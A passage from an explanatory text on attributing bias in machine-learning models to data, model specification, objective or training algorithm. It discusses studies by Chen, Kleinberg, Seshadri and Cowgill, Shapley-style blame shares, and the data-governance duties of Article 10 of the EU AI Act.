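A single run of each rule could have misled her, because SGD with seed 3 has a smaller gap than Adam with seed 2. If she treats the ten runs as unrelated, the average difference of 1.6 has a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be due to chance. (The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and its true value.) But the two rules' gaps rise and fall together from seed to seed. When she compares the rules within each seed, the standard error drops to about 0.24, so the difference of 1.6 is good evidence that the rule matters.

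Pairing runs in this way helps only if a seed affects both rules similarly. Otherwise the engineer needs many more runs. If the gap typically varies by 2 points between runs, it takes 32 runs of each rule to reduce the standard error of the difference to half a point. Such experiments can take a lot of computing time. Tan and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for their benchmark.

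Changing the update rule usually requires changing the step size too, because a step size that suits Adam is often far too small for SGD. An engineer who keeps the old step size may be comparing a well-tuned procedure with a badly tuned one. Tan and colleagues found that most specialised methods for reducing disparities did not reliably beat carefully tuned ordinary training, so some reported improvements may reflect poorly tuned baselines. If the engineer retunes the step size, however, she measures the combined effect of the rule and its settings.

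Changes to the data can have unintended effects too. If a dataset has 900 examples of one group and 100 of another, discarding 800 from the larger group balances the dataset but also shrinks it to 200 examples. The right comparison is with an unbalanced sample of the same size, which would have 180 examples of one group and 20 of the other.

### Statistical bias, variance and noise

Another approach is to study the errors themselves. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, imagine training the same kind of model on many samples from one population. For squared error, they divide each group's average error into three terms:

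error = noise + statistical bias + variance

- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes.
- Statistical bias is the squared distance between the best possible prediction and the average prediction of the trained models.
- Variance measures how widely the trained models' predictions scatter around their own average.

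If the best prediction for someone is 20 and the trained models predict 17 on average, the statistical bias is 3², or 9. The table applies the split to two invented groups and adds the remedy that Chen and colleagues suggest for each term.

| Term | Group P | Group Q | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 5 | 1 | Measure additional features |
| Statistical bias | 1 | 9 | 8 | Use a more flexible model |
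| Variance | 1 | 4 | 3 | Collect more examples |
| Total error | 6 | 18 | 12 | |

Here a more flexible model is the most promising remedy, since statistical bias accounts for 8 of the 12 points. Unlike the economists' decomposition of average predictions, this one includes errors that cancel within a group. (It is less tidy for yes-or-no decisions. Where most of the trained models get a case wrong, variance reduces the error, because some models disagree with the mistaken majority.)

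An engineer can estimate variance by resampling the data and retraining. Noise and statistical bias are much harder to separate when a model has many inputs. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels out when an engineer compares the errors of two models that use the same inputs.

To predict the effect of more data, Chen and colleagues fit a curve to each group's error at different sample sizes:

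error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples and the other symbols are constants estimated for each group. If α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is 0.2 with 400 examples and 0.12 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1. A difference in δ between groups is therefore a disparity that more data of the same kind won't remove.

One test of this method used census records of 32,561 people and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples reduced the gap in missed cases by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in missed cases and 8 in false alarms.

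Chen and colleagues then looked for groups in which the disparity between men and women was especially large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the available features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

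In a second study, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), but the model's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A third study predicted the ratings in book reviews, where the squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. Chen and colleagues estimate that more examples from the less represented gender could remove this gap completely.

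Statistical bias, variance and noise do not correspond to the four parts of the pipeline. In the one-parameter model with groups A and B, group B's error of 81 is all statistical bias. There is no noise once the group is known, and no variance if every training sample has the same 90–10 mix. A more flexible model would remove this error. But when the training algorithm capped each example's gradient at 2, group B's statistical bias rose to about 98, even though the model was just as flexible. An engineer who blamed all statistical bias on the model specification would miss the effect of the cap.

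Chen and colleagues assume that the same training data always lead to the same predictions. If the random seed also affects the predictions, its effect can count as variance, but then smaller steps at the end of training, or an average of several models, may work better than more data. The split can't detect faults in the target, such as the use of medical cost as a proxy for need, because it measures errors against the recorded outcomes.

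### Retraining another developer's model

Kleinberg and colleagues treat discrimination cases as a matter of finding what caused a disparity. A gap in hiring could come from the outcome the employer chose to predict, the available inputs, real differences between applicants, or a screening rule that does not make the best use of its inputs. An outsider can test the last possibility by training a new model on the same data and target and comparing the results.

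Suppose a company trains the model with parameters c and b for only two steps. The squared errors are 0.81 for group A and 53.29 for group B, so the average loss is about 6.06. An auditor with the same data, loss function and model trains for 50 steps and gets an average loss below 0.001, with almost no error for either group. Under-optimisation therefore accounts for practically the whole disparity in the company's model.

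An audit may also explain only part of an error. If the company uses the one-parameter model and caps gradients at 2, its average loss is about 9.8 and group B's error is 98. When the auditor removes the cap, the average loss falls to 9 and group B's error falls to 81. The auditor can attribute 17 points of group B's error to the cap but must look for another cause of the remaining 81.

On real data, the auditor should also compare the models on new examples, because a lower training loss may mean only that the second model has memorised more. Some companies stop training early for this reason.

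Comparing losses can't show which part is responsible when several solutions fit equally well. In the core-and-shortcut example, gradient descent reached a training loss of zero and still got the minority case wrong. No solution could have a lower loss, and rerunning the same procedure would give the same weights. An auditor would need to try other update rules, starting points and seeds, and check whether the groups' results changed while the training loss stayed the same. If they did, the data, objective and model specification allowed more than one result, and the training algorithm determined which one occurred.

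Finding the responsible part depends on good records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make them available for experiments. They point out that systems for online search and advertising may retrain so often that nobody keeps enough to reconstruct them later. An audit of the training algorithm also needs the program that ran, the seed and the stopping time. A published formula isn't enough because the program may not match it. Several PPO programs, for example, unintentionally divided by length.

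### Matching training and test conditions

Sometimes a disparity seems to arise during training only because the researcher has compared two different things. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated whether the image generator Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data. They chose 62 occupations and sampled 500 training images for each, using captions that mentioned the occupation. They then generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used a classifier to estimate the share of women. Their measure was

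amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But more than half the captions included the person's gender, while none of the prompts did. People tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of captions for female mechanics included it, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

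Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women, and the captions state the gender of about 14 of the women and 24 of the men. That leaves 6 women and 56 men whose captions, like the prompts, don't state gender, so women make up about 10% of this group. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would generate about 10% women. A researcher who compared that with the overall 20% would wrongly conclude that the model had halved the share of women.

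Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were more like the prompts.

| Captions of the training images | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompt that don't state gender | 4.35 |

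Better matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification without any change to the model. When Seshadri and colleagues matched the texts exactly, by using training captions as prompts, the amplification was minimal. This is strong evidence that the training algorithm added little to the imbalance. (The averages leave out occupations whose imbalance changed direction between the training and generated images.)

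The explanation doesn't make the generated images more balanced, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time. Researchers also need to match conditions when they compare stages of language-model training, but the study of OLMo 3's stories could not fully do this.

### An experiment on programmers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested two popular explanations for algorithmic bias, that it comes from the training data or that it comes from the people who write the programs. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built a model to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information in a job application. Most did the task as graded homework for an intensive course at a research university, and 60 were freelancers. Each model predicted scores for 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

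The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- The first group received training data with a realistic selection problem.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the same flawed data as the first, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

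In *Biased Programmers?*, the experiment's preregistration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the flawed data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. They also planned to vary the incentives, with two passing standards and two levels of extra credit for students. To test directly for discrimination, they included pairs of profiles that differed only in gender.

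Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The study found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased programs if they were women, belonged to a minority or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias. But two men's prediction errors were more likely to coincide than a man's and a woman's, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy.

One-third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more to incentives. If better data reduced a disparity by 9 points, for example, about 3 of those points would come from the engineers' extra effort. A laboratory experiment that replaced the data but kept the program fixed would miss those 3 points.

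The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance rather than their systematic errors. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most engineers didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

These results count against the idea that prejudiced programmers are the main problem, at least in this task. They provide little evidence about the training algorithm, because the engineers could choose their own methods and the experiment did not vary those separately. The size of the data's effect also depends on how heavily the researchers skewed the sample. Because the target was an objective test score, the experiment could not measure the harm a poor target would do.

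### Why shares of blame can be undefined

There is often no single way to divide a disparity into a percentage that comes from the data and a percentage that comes from the model. In the example with groups A and B, an engineer can address the disparity by balancing the data, adding a separate term for group B, or both.

| Training data | Term for group B | Group A's error | Group B's error | Gap |
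|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | No | 1 | 81 | 80 |
| 50–50 | No | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 90–10 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–50 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the engineer balances the data first, the gap falls by 80 and adding the group term then changes nothing, so the data seem responsible for the whole gap. If she adds the group term first, the model specification seems responsible for all of it. The original gap required both the unbalanced data and the missing term, so it makes no sense to assign a percentage of it to each.

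One response is to average over the two orders, which gives each part 40 points. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats the parts evenly and always adds up to the total, but it doesn't show that only the group term brings the errors to 0, even though both remedies close the gap.

The shares also depend on the measure. Suppose the engineer tries to explain group B's error of 81 instead of the gap. Balancing the data reduces that error by 56 if she does it first and by 0 if she does it second, an average of 28. Adding the group term reduces it by 81 if she does it first and by 25 if she does it second, an average of 53. The model specification's share is now almost twice the data's, even though the data and models are the same.

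They also depend on the alternative. If the engineer could change the mix only to 80–20, the best single prediction would be 2, with errors of 4 and 64. The gap would fall from 80 to 60, and averaging over both orders would attribute 10 points to the data and 70 to the group term.

Averages can also mislead when two changes work only together. In the hair-colour experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, combining the worst-group objective with early stopping raised the lowest group accuracy by 47.2 points. Averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which they can be added attributes 31.65 points to the objective and 15.55 to early stopping, even though the objective alone had no effect on that accuracy and early stopping alone lowered it.

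Reporting every combination, as the table does, is more informative, but the compute needed grows quickly. Two options for each of the four parts give 16 combinations, or 80 training runs with five seeds each. Tan and colleagues did not try to name the source of bias in each of their datasets, because most combine several problems, such as poor images, uneven classes and misleading correlations.

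### The cause and the best place for a repair

Changing one part of the pipeline can reduce a disparity that other parts caused. In the one-parameter model, any training algorithm that reaches the minimum produces a gap of 80, so the gap comes from the data, objective and model specification. Now suppose an engineer starts gradient descent at c = 10 with a step size of 0.1 and stops after four steps. The prediction is then about 4.69, and the errors are about 22 for group A and 28 for group B. The gap has fallen from 80 to about 6, although only the training algorithm changed.

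This would be a poor fix because it would raise the average loss from 9 to about 23, and two more steps would widen the gap again to about 33. Adding the group term would be better if the engineer is allowed to use group membership.

In other cases, the training algorithm may be the best place to fix a problem that the data created. Some words are rare because of how people write, and nobody would want to make every word equally common in the training text. Replacing gradient descent with Adam lets a language model learn rare words much faster from the same text. Adam is therefore a good remedy for the imbalance in the data, although the slow learning also depended on gradient descent.

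The best fix also depends on what the developer can control. Stinson's cases showed that finding a fault does not establish who is to blame for it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules on bias in the data for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Under the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, providers, the companies that develop or commission these systems, must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

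Article 10 covers more than the size and accuracy of a dataset. It requires stating assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which could expose a bad proxy such as medical cost. It also requires examining data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance* shows that the list of required practices begins with "the relevant design choices", but these are practices for managing datasets.

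Article 10 sets no comparable duty to examine the update rule, the stopping time or a cap on gradients. A provider could have representative, accurate data and still deploy a model whose training had disadvantaged a small group. The Act's separate requirements on risk management and accuracy apply to the whole system, so the law may still cover such a disparity. But a provider that checked only what Article 10 requires could miss the cause.

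These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists them as starting on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so companies still lacked an official standard for examining data for bias.

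The amendment that postponed the duties also changed who may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. Comparing groups requires knowing or estimating who belongs to which group, and European data-protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves that exception to a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The exception applies only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. According to the preamble, it should take effect before the high-risk duties so that providers can prepare.

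For providers of high-risk systems, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu ties this permission to the data duties in Article 10. The permission clearly covers checking whether a dataset under-represents an ethnic group, but it is less certain that it covers an experiment comparing two optimisers on the same data.
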